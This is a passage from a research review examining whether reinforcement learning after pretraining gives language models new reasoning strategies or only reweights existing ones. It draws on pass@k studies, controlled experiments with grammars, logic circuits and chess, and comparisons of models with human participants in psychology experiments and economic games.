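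In the most extreme example, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which controlled small changes throughout the network. RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 196 numbers and harder training problems, RL achieved 87% of the average improvement from adjusting all 7.6 billion weights. An update this small can't contain a new body of mathematics, so it must change how the model uses what it had already learned. The effect may be unusually strong in Qwen models, which may have been pretrained on similar problems.

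### Byrnes's argument that imitation does most of the work

In July 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation still supplies most of a language model's ability, even though RL matters a great deal in practice. He starts by comparing how much information each method can provide. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, and less if the result is predictable. When a model succeeds 4% of the time, each reward provides about 0.24 bits on average.

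The difference is much larger for long tasks. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that RL on these tasks can deliver less than one bit per million generated tokens, and around a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same compute. Byrnes therefore suggests that RL might supply only 0.01% of the information even if it used half of the training compute. Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less.

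Byrnes also gives an invented example in "bits of selection", which count how many times training doubles the chance of success. Suppose imitation raises a model's success rate from about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the rate for a network producing random text, to 0.1%, a gain of 322 bits. If RL then raises the rate to 90%, it adds only 10 bits. Byrnes supports the conclusion with results on pass@k and the fact that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable, and also draws a conclusion about how ruthlessly models pursue their goals.

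The example is a reasonable way to divide credit for a finished ability, since an untrained network can't write a sentence, but it is much less informative about whether RL changes how a model works. In the worked example, raising the rare route from 0.01% to 95.7% takes about 13 bits, so by this measure replacing nearly all of a model's human methods would look trivial next to learning to write.

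Beren Millidge argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that most of the information in pretraining concerns details that don't affect whether a model completes a task, such as which of two synonyms comes next. The reward in RL carries few bits, but all of them concern success. Millidge argues that this is why RL can produce large improvements in tens or hundreds of steps, and notes that a small change to a large model's weights can produce a big change in behaviour. Some replies to Byrnes apply the same reasoning to character. They suggest that specifying a model's goals and general habits of reasoning takes far less information than specifying the facts it knows, but that the goals and habits matter far more.

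Part of Millidge's evidence is disputed. Millidge says that RL beats repeated SFT on a model's own successful answers, and attributes this to RL's more focused objective. But in the chemistry experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, a method they describe as equivalent to such SFT behaved much like GRPO. Morris and colleagues have an explanation that fits both results better. They propose that over many fresh samples, the features that lead to reward accumulate, while irrelevant ones cancel out. Millidge and Byrnes agree that RL needs a strong base model and can't supply the information needed to learn language from scratch.

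The information gap may also shrink as training methods change. According to one reply to Byrnes, a developer can let a model search at length for a solution, have it write a shorter version without the dead ends, and then train on that version token by token. The reward still supplies only one bit, but the model learns from every token of a solution it found through search. If another company trains on the published reasoning of such a model, the method is imitation even though RL shaped the text. Byrnes counts this case as RL, which makes the line between imitation and RL hard to apply to models like Olmo 3, whose midtraining data included text from a reasoning model.

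Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their compute goes to RL. Byrnes first recalled hearing a figure above 50%, then adopted a commenter's rough estimate of 20%, but said the true share could still exceed half. Another commenter argued from the 20% figure that, if companies divide their spending sensibly, the last dollar spent on RL should improve a model about as much as the last dollar spent on pretraining. Pretraining could still have contributed most of a model's capability, because its returns have diminished as companies have scaled it up.

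More compute could also take RL beyond the easy improvements. In the comments on *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, one reader argues that RL makes the easiest improvements first, so it makes existing methods more reliable before it builds anything new. On this view, most published experiments stopped too early to show what happens once those improvements run out.

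## Test whether training created a new strategy

After RL, a model can score higher because it has learned a new way to solve problems or because it uses an old way more often. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the base model many more attempts. If the base model then solves the same problems, RL may only have made existing solutions more frequent.

### How pass@k works

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success, is therefore:

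pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1,024 of 1 − 0.999^1,024, or about 64%. Someone who saw only single attempts would conclude that the model can't solve the problem.

Researchers don't know p in practice, so they draw n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a correct one. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, one correct answer in 1,024 attempts gives an estimated pass@16 of 1.6%. A model's benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all the problems.

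This average can rise at small k and fall at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and RL raises one rate to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

The test can mislead in both directions. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, the whole solution has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so sampling will practically never produce it. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its attempts. RL has then made the problem solvable in practice without teaching the model any new kind of step.

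A base model can also pass without really solving the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt, which again gives a pass@1,024 of about 64%.

### Evidence that RL selects existing solutions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made pass@k central to the dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RL on mathematics, code and visual problems. The RL models scored higher when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts.

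They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, where tests make lucky guesses very unlikely, the RL model solved 20, and the model before RL had solved all but one of those. Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, raised the pass@k curve above the base model's at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, whereas distillation can introduce new ones.

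To check whether the base model was guessing, they read its reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems. But it can be hard to decide what counts as valid. One solution they print as correct is for a problem about the possessions of 900 residents of a town. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 where its own method requires 905. The two errors cancel, so the model reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but a strict marker would reject the solution.

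They also argue that the RL model's answers are highly predictable to the base model. They tested this on 16 answers to each of two problems, using perplexity, which reflects how improbable each token was under the base model, averaged over all the tokens. As with average KL, a solution can have a low value per token and still be rare as a whole.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so that they would know what was in the training data. The data included solutions in recognizable formats, some in code and others in ordinary language. RL on school word problems then made a 150-million-parameter model write almost all its solutions in one of the code formats within a single pass through the problems. Accuracy rose most during this switch, and pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of RL.

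RL usually favoured the format in which the model was already most accurate, even if it was not the most common. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another, yet converged on the second, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the more common format in pretraining, RL settled on that format instead and ended with lower accuracy, which shows that selection by reward can pick the worse of two existing methods.

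Results with random rewards also suggest that a model can improve without discovering a new strategy. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* cites a finding that training with random rewards raised Qwen models' mathematics scores, although the effect did not carry over to other model families. A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so the improvement must have come from something the Qwen models could already do.

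### Evidence that RL builds new abilities

ProRL (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, is the usual counterexample. It runs RL for much longer, with a KL penalty and periodic resets. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ProRL reports solutions that sampling from the base model does not reach, with the largest gains where the base model starts out weak. Tu and colleagues also warn that many published gains come from comparing models under unequal conditions. Several widely cited gains shrank or vanished when both models had the same number of attempts, the same prompts and the same version of the test.

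Stricter grading can also reverse the result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Wen and colleagues then counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By that measure, the RL model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which were released too late to be in the base model's training data.

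The reasoning was judged by another language model, which was distilled from a DeepSeek reasoning model and so may have been biased toward a familiar style. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand and agreed that the errors it found were errors. Their stricter measure showed much less difference between the base and trained models on easier tests, which the base model could already solve with correct reasoning given enough attempts.

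Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that is hard to solve by guessing or memory. They first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters. They then used RL to reward the model for predicting the result of applying one function after another. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, g(f(abc)) is ccbbaa. After RL, the model could handle combinations it had never seen, including chains longer than any in its RL training. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

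The model learned to combine functions only when the training problems required it. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues report that RL on the separate functions improved those skills but didn't teach the model to combine them. They argue that earlier pass@k results came from tasks on which base models already did well, so RL had little to add.

Other experiments mostly agree on this condition but disagree about how much RL can build. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, but the models usually failed when a problem required two skills together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on separate skills might not be enough for tasks that combine them, although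 training on the combined tasks improved the separate skills.

*Select and Improve* (2026) contradicts Yuan and colleagues more directly. In its experiments with chained algebra problems, a model that had seen two-part examples during SFT learned through RL to solve chains of three to five parts. A model that had learned the same individual operations without any two-part examples didn't improve at all. In these experiments, RL extended the skill of combining steps only when SFT had already introduced it.

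The shape of a solution matters as well as its length, but a single pass@k score doesn't distinguish between shapes. *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. RL-trained models reused familiar calculations in trees of unseen shapes. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained weak on some lopsided trees even when they did better on mirror-image trees of the same depth.

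### Evidence from inside the models

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They used each reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its chains of thought into 5 to 15 types of reasoning move, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each type, they looked for a pattern of numbers that would make the base model perform that move when added to the base model's internal activity. The base model then wrote solutions while the reasoning model's activity determined when to add each pattern.

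With four RL-trained models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the combination recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models while intervening on only about 5–12% of tokens. With four distilled models, it recovered about 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning moves it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

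This supports the selection view for fairly standard mathematics problems, but it is weaker evidence about the hardest ones, where discovery would matter most. It also leaves a quarter of the gap unexplained. The method requires running the reasoning model alongside the base model to identify where their predictions differ, which could help the base model more than a general sense of timing would.

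Most of these experiments used open models released in 2024 or 2025, with at most 32 billion parameters. The strongest models in late 2026 are much more capable, and outsiders can't repeat the test on them without their base models. The older results show what particular amounts and types of RL did, not the most that RL can do. Two controlled studies from July 2026 show the process more clearly, because the researchers trained small models from scratch and knew everything in the training data.

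### Watching shortcuts form in a rewrite grammar

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, invented a small symbolic language with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one or more fixed strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. The rules in one of their examples include a → qs, q → nd and s → iq. Given the string ndiq, the model has to shrink it to a. Because the rules are known, a program can classify every contraction the model writes:

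- **Primitive:** the model applies one rule at a time, going from ndiq to qiq, then to qs, then to a.
- **Parallel:** it makes two independent contractions at once, going directly from ndiq to qs.
- **Macro:** it merges successive contractions into one, going directly from qiq to a.
- **Spurious:** it writes something the rules don't allow, such as replacing nd with a.

The model was pretrained only on random chains of single-rule expansions and contractions. RL then gave it a reward of 1 if its work was in the right format and ended with the right letter. The reward did not depend on whether each contraction was valid, so the model could have learned to reach the right letter through invalid ones.

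Answers could contain at most 256 tokens, which made shortcuts necessary for the harder problems. At the lowest of five difficulty levels, a solution using only primitive steps fit within the limit. Each higher level needed one more primitive step, so at the highest level such a solution was four steps too long. RL training used the three lowest levels, and the test included all five.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 test problems at the lowest level and 3, 1, 0 and 0 at the four higher levels. After RL, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The change came late in training. Primitive contractions dominated at first, but macros began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook them near iteration 12,500. The model discovered new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, it had already used most of its macros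 at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stable set of procedures.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the model's successful attempts and trains it to imitate them. This method improved faster at first, then levelled off. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but many were spurious. The difference comes from how each method treats failed attempts. Suppose a group of four attempts contains two successes and two failures, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and imitates the shortcut along with the rest of the successful attempt. For GRPO, the direction of the update depends on:

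(share of successes with the shortcut) − (share of failures with the shortcut)

Here that is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. A reward for final answers can therefore favour valid steps without anyone checking them, as long as invalid steps appear more often in failures. This calculation leaves out the cap on updates and the KL penalty.

The pretraining data still mattered. When contractions rarely followed one another in that data, RL never reliably produced macros or parallel contractions. Raising the total number of contractions didn't help unless they also came in sequences. RL could therefore produce shortcuts that the base model hadn't seen, but only if the base model had been trained on the chains that they compress.

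The zero scores at the two hardest levels are strong evidence that the base model had no usable shortcuts, but they don't show that it lacked the knowledge to solve the problems. A primitive solution always existed but was too long for the limit. RL taught the model a shorter way to solve problems it could in principle have solved with familiar steps.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to simplify logic circuits. They disguised the logical operations as meaningless tokens, and SFT taught the model to remove one operation at a time. RL again rewarded correct final answers under a tight length limit. On the four levels that required shortcuts, each with 40 circuits, the RL model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 attempts. The SFT version rarely solved any of these, even in 1,024 attempts. Every intermediate step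 in the RL model's successful solutions was valid.

The circuits also show how far the shortcuts generalized. XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so Y XOR Y is always false.

| Shortcut | Required during RL? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

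None of these shortcuts appeared in the SFT examples. The model transferred its method to a new case with the same structure, where part of the expression has a constant value and drops out. It never found the last shortcut, which works for a different reason.

### From human chess games to puzzles

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models first learned to predict moves in human games from Lichess. SFT then taught them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, RL trained them on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. Like AlphaGo, the models started from human play, but they searched by writing out moves instead of using a separate search program.

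For each puzzle position, the researchers sampled 128 chains of thought and estimated the probability of every legal move. They compared the SFT model with the same model after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move the model already preferred and left the correct one outside the top three.

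One of the hardest puzzles shows both effects. After pretraining, the model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. SFT spread the probability over many moves without favouring the correct one. Over 750 steps of RL, the correct move became the most probable, but another wrong move kept a substantial share.

Shen and colleagues tested whether RL had only sharpened the earlier preferences. They raised each move's earlier probability to a fixed power and rescaled the results. The best fit used a power of 1.35 but accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models. This kind of sharpening also can't change the order of the moves, so it can't lift a correct move from far down the list into the top three.

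Their threshold for a rare move is much looser than the grammar study's standard of zero successes. A move with a probability of 2% would appear at least once in 128 independent attempts about 92% of the time. But a puzzle may require several such moves in a row. If three moves each have a probability of 4%, their joint probability is 0.0064%, and the full solution would appear in only about 6% of sets of 1,024 attempts. Pass@k can therefore miss a long solution even when the model sometimes makes each of the required moves, and here the probabilities of individual moves reveal this.

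The mixture of effects also helps explain the disputed benchmark results. In the larger chess models, RL raised pass@1, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. The models found new correct moves in some puzzles, but in others they became more likely to choose wrong moves, which made those puzzles harder to solve by repeated sampling. Average pass@16 can therefore barely change even when results improve on some puzzles and worsen on others.

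Models that predicted human games better before RL solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. During RL, the models came to consider a wider range of moves, and better ones, but they looked hardly any further ahead.

### New to the model, familiar to people

Both sides of this dispute compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Testing whether its methods are human requires comparing them with people's, because a procedure can be new to the model and still be one that any experienced person would recognize.

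The shortcuts in the grammar resemble those people develop with practice. Someone learning algebra might solve 3(x + 2) = 15 by dividing both sides by 3, writing x + 2 = 5, and then subtracting 2. With practice, the same person writes x = 3 immediately. Psychologists call this grouping of smaller units chunking, and have studied it in experts since at least 1973, when William Chase and Herbert Simon published their work on how chess players perceive positions. Abdulsalam and colleagues also draw this comparison. Yuan and colleagues compare how their model combines functions to how people build new cognitive skills from old ones. On this evidence, RL created new procedures through a process that resembles human practice.

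Shen and colleagues trained their SFT chess model on ordinary online games, many of them quick games between amateurs. A grandmaster might immediately find a move that this model gives a low probability, so the low probability reflects the players in the training data more than the limits of human thought.

Even when RL only selects among strategies a model already has, it can make the model less humanlike. The small model in *Echo Chamber* could already answer word problems in ordinary language and in code, and RL pushed it towards code, which most people wouldn't use for a school word problem. The larger model, trained on the same mixture and with the same reward, moved towards ordinary language, which made its answers look more human, although that had been its rarest format.

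Chunking may also produce different shortcuts in people and models. People's chunks depend on what they have practised and how much they can hold in mind. The circuit model formed its chunks under a limit of 128 tokens and kept the ones that helped it earn reward. It never used the absorption law, (X AND Y) OR X → X, which logic textbooks teach. People given the same disguised operations might miss it too. Testing them on the same circuits would show whether they form the same shortcuts in the same order and make the same mistakes as they learn.

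## Compare models with human participants

For decades, psychologists have recorded how people choose, judge and make mistakes in controlled experiments. Running a model through the same experiments before and after post-training shows whether training made it more like those people. Some researchers compare the answers, and others how much work each problem takes. The models' answers have become slightly less like people's, but the amount of work they do still roughly follows how hard people find each problem.

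### How to score a model on human choices

The standard method tests how well a model predicts a participant's responses. For each response, researchers give the model a transcript of the instructions, the questions and the participant's earlier responses. They take the probability p that the model gave to the participant's actual choice and calculate −ln p, the negative log-likelihood. This is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.61 for 1%. The model's score is the average over all responses, and a lower score means better predictions.

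Suppose that 70 out of 100 people answer a two-choice question correctly and 30 choose a tempting wrong answer.

| Probability the model gives to the correct answer | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.69 |
| 70% (the same as people) | 0.61 |
| 99% (almost always correct) | 1.39 |

The last score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61. The accurate model predicts the 70 correct answers almost perfectly, but the 30 mistakes add so much to its score that it does worse than a coin flip. Any model more than about 86% confident in the correct answer would also score worse than the coin flip. The same confidence would give an excellent score on a question that everyone answers correctly, so the method penalizes accuracy only on questions that some people get wrong.

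### Post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting people

Binz and colleagues applied this method to Psych-201, the dataset of transcripts described at the start of the report. It contains about 25.9 million responses from hundreds of experiments, including gambles, memory tests and moral dilemmas. They scored models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. For each experiment, they calculated Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average scores of a base model and its post-trained version, divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive d means that the post-trained model predicted people's responses less well.

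The average d was 0.14 for reasoning models, 0.07 for models trained to process images, and 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests. The base model scored better in almost every direct comparison, but the differences were small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen score from a reasoning model would be worse than one from its base model about 54% of the time.

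The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average d rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same generations, so worse base models don't explain the growing gap. Post-training changed in many ways over this period, and the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

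Every type of experiment showed some loss, but the largest losses were in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models predict people's responses in language tasks especially well because they are models of human language. In reasoning tasks, people rely on rules of thumb that lead to predictable mistakes, and training for correct answers may overwrite what the base model learned about those mistakes.

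Overconfidence can badly hurt a score, as the worked example shows, but it doesn't fully explain the result. Binz and colleagues checked this by counting how often a model's most likely response matched the participant's. Raising a model's confidence from 70% to 99% doesn't change which response it ranks first, so overconfidence alone would have left this count unchanged. The post-trained models matched people less often, so their rankings had changed too.

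Describing each participant to the model did not help it predict that person's responses. Binz and colleagues added interview-style answers about age, gender, nationality and education, plus clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The effect on predictions ranged from d = −0.02 to 0.02 and was negligible even in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour. Such personas can make a model's answers resemble those of a population, but for predicting an individual, the person's earlier responses, which are already in the transcript, may be more informative than a short biography.

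Fine-tuning on human choices had the opposite effect. Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, an earlier collection of 10.7 million human choices from 160 experiments. It predicted people's behavior better than its base model did on tasks outside its training data (average improvement d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). Training after pretraining can therefore bring a model closer to people if it learns to predict human choices.

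Centaur's advantage weakens on unfamiliar tasks. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data. All 14 predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than the best untrained model, but only three beat it in 18 unfamiliar experiments. In the familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur.

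A model can also predict people well without thinking as they do. Other researchers found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions, or removed everything except the participant's past choices, which suggests that it might exploit habits such as pressing the same key repeatedly. When Oh and Gobet tested this by hiding the content of the questions and feedback but leaving the past choices, their models lost 75.7% of what they had learned, so past choices alone could not explain the models' accuracy. Even so, Oh and Gobet see such models as estimates of how predictable people are in a given experiment, not as theories of cognition, because the models don't explain how a person arrives at a choice.

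### What the worse predictions can show about RL

Psych-201 is weak evidence about RL in particular, because every kind of post-training, including training on images, made models worse at predicting people, and developers usually combine RL with SFT. The method also scores each human response directly, so a reasoning model does not write the chain of thought that RL trained it to produce.

A model may also score worse because it gives better answers, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Language was one of the areas where post-training lowered scores the most, and the language experiments in Psych-201 include tasks with no correct answer, such as naming the words that another word brings to mind.

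Earlier research found a similar trade-off for intuitive mistakes. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) that OpenAI's models began making humanlike intuitive errors as they grew more capable, but that these errors disappeared in ChatGPT. Binz and colleagues cite several studies with similar results. Exceptions include a 2024 finding that instruction tuning introduced biases that the base models didn't have.

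Reading times offer a test that doesn't depend on correct answers. People read predictable words faster, so researchers check whether people read more slowly the words to which a model assigns low probability. Binz and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which base models predicted reading times better than their instruction-tuned versions did. They also cite a 2023 study in which larger models predicted reading times less well than smaller ones, so size alone can make a model less like human readers.

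### Economic games show the direction of the change

The effects of post-training are clearer in games with several rounds. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. In one game, the players bargained over money that lost value each round. In others, they negotiated a price, or decided over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's claims about a product. They also played repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray.

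Shapira and colleagues compared base models with their further-trained versions, counting a win for the one whose predictions correlated more strongly with what people did. They left out pairs in which neither predicted well. In the repeated games, base models won 213 comparisons and lost 22. The further-trained versions won more often when there was no history of play, including in the first round of the same games.

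| Human decisions | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-round matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

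In the one-round matrix games, people's choices correlated fairly closely (0.62) with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions were also closer to the equilibrium (an average correlation of 0.41) than the base models' were (0.28). In repeated games, people retaliate, build reputations and react to what happened in the last round. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training turns a model of what people do into a model of what people approve of. They explain this with the KL-penalty formula given earlier, which favours responses that raters like, and these are unlikely to include retaliation and bluffing.

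When Shapira and colleagues explicitly asked models to predict what a human would do in bargaining and negotiation, base models did better than post-trained models in 105 comparisons and worse in 3. This makes it less likely that the post-trained models fell behind only because they were choosing good moves instead of predicting a person's. Base models also kept an advantage of about 5 to 1 both when the two versions received the same plain text and when they both received the post-trained model's chat format.

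The human participants played against language models, often without being told, so the results may not fully carry over to games between people. The study also treats post-training as a single step, though it usually combines SFT with RLHF or DPO. It shows that whether post-trained models are less humanlike depends on the situation, but it can't show how outcome-based RL would change these predictions.

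Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, came closer to isolating a stage by testing checkpoints saved during preference training. They used a task about politeness. A friend asks about a cake that deserves one star out of five, and the speaker chooses among eight descriptions. People who want to be both informative and kind often choose an indirect phrase such as "not amazing". A mathematical model of polite speech assigns each phrase a value:

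U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

The last term is the value of appearing to balance honesty and kindness in a particular way. A speaker is more likely to choose phrases with a higher U, so researchers can estimate the three weights from a person's or language model's choices.

Murthy and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on two sets of preference data, using either DPO or PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The weight the models gave to being informative and being kind shifted most during the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model appeared to have a larger lasting effect than the preference data or the training method. In a separate test of commercial models, the reasoning versions gave more weight to information than to kindness. Asking models to be informative or kind changed their choices more than it changed people's. The DPO and PPO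 runs used preference data, so they don't show how rewarding only correct answers would affect politeness.

### Models still work harder on problems that people find hard

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues tested whether problems that take people longer to solve also take reasoning models more tokens. They timed people on seven types of problem and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought for the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic required the least work from both people and models. ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids, required the most.

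Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with human response times. Within a type of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Across the averages for the seven types, it was 0.97, although seven points are very few. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that the correlations within each type ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. It also found that harder content-moderation decisions increased the effort of both people and reasoning models.

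*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison without the ARC puzzles and added three other kinds of models: DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company as R1; six models trained by SFT to imitate R1's reasoning; and six ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families as the imitators.

| | Average accuracy | Correlation between tokens and human times |
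|---|---|---|
| People | 85.5% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.56 |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 85.7% | 0.53 |
| Six models that imitate R1 | 90.0% | 0.34 |

R1 was much more accurate than people, yet its effort followed human difficulty most closely. A model can match people's effort without matching their choices because the choice measure depends on the final answer, while the effort measure depends on the relative amount of work. Suppose that 60% of people solve a hard problem and take 20 seconds, while an easy one takes them 5 seconds. A base model that gives the hard problem's correct answer a probability of 60% gets the best possible choice score, 0.67. If RL raises that probability to 99%, the score worsens to 1.85. But if the trained model writes 800 tokens for the hard problem and 200 for the easy one, the ratio is 4 to 1, the same as for people's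 times.

Some of this match must come from the problems themselves. A sum with more digits takes more steps for any person or model that works through it digit by digit, even if they have little else in common. Some of AlphaGo Zero's agreement with professionals likewise came from the game itself. A correlation in effort is therefore weaker evidence of a shared method than it may seem.

DeepSeek-V3 and the instruction-tuned models already followed human difficulty fairly well, so Hu and colleagues' figures support a more modest claim than their description of humanlike effort as a product of RL. V3 also went through RLHF, so it doesn't show what a base model would do. The evidence is clearer that imitating R1's reasoning made the match worse. The imitators used about 2.4 times as many tokens relative to their accuracy as the ordinary instruction-tuned models.

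Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to SFT giving every token equal weight, including filler, while RL keeps long reasoning only if it leads to correct answers. But GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so any advantage of RL would have to come from comparing many new attempts, including failures.

### Objections to comparing tokens with time

Critics questioned whether token counts measure effort. Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long chains of thought for trivial questions such as 2 + 2. Dujmović argued that similar behaviour does not imply similar mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity in behaviour and did not claim that people and models use the same algorithm.

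Hu and Wang then tested GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at three effort settings. The correlation with human times barely changed, but this is weak evidence that the match is robust, because the settings often barely changed the length of the reasoning.

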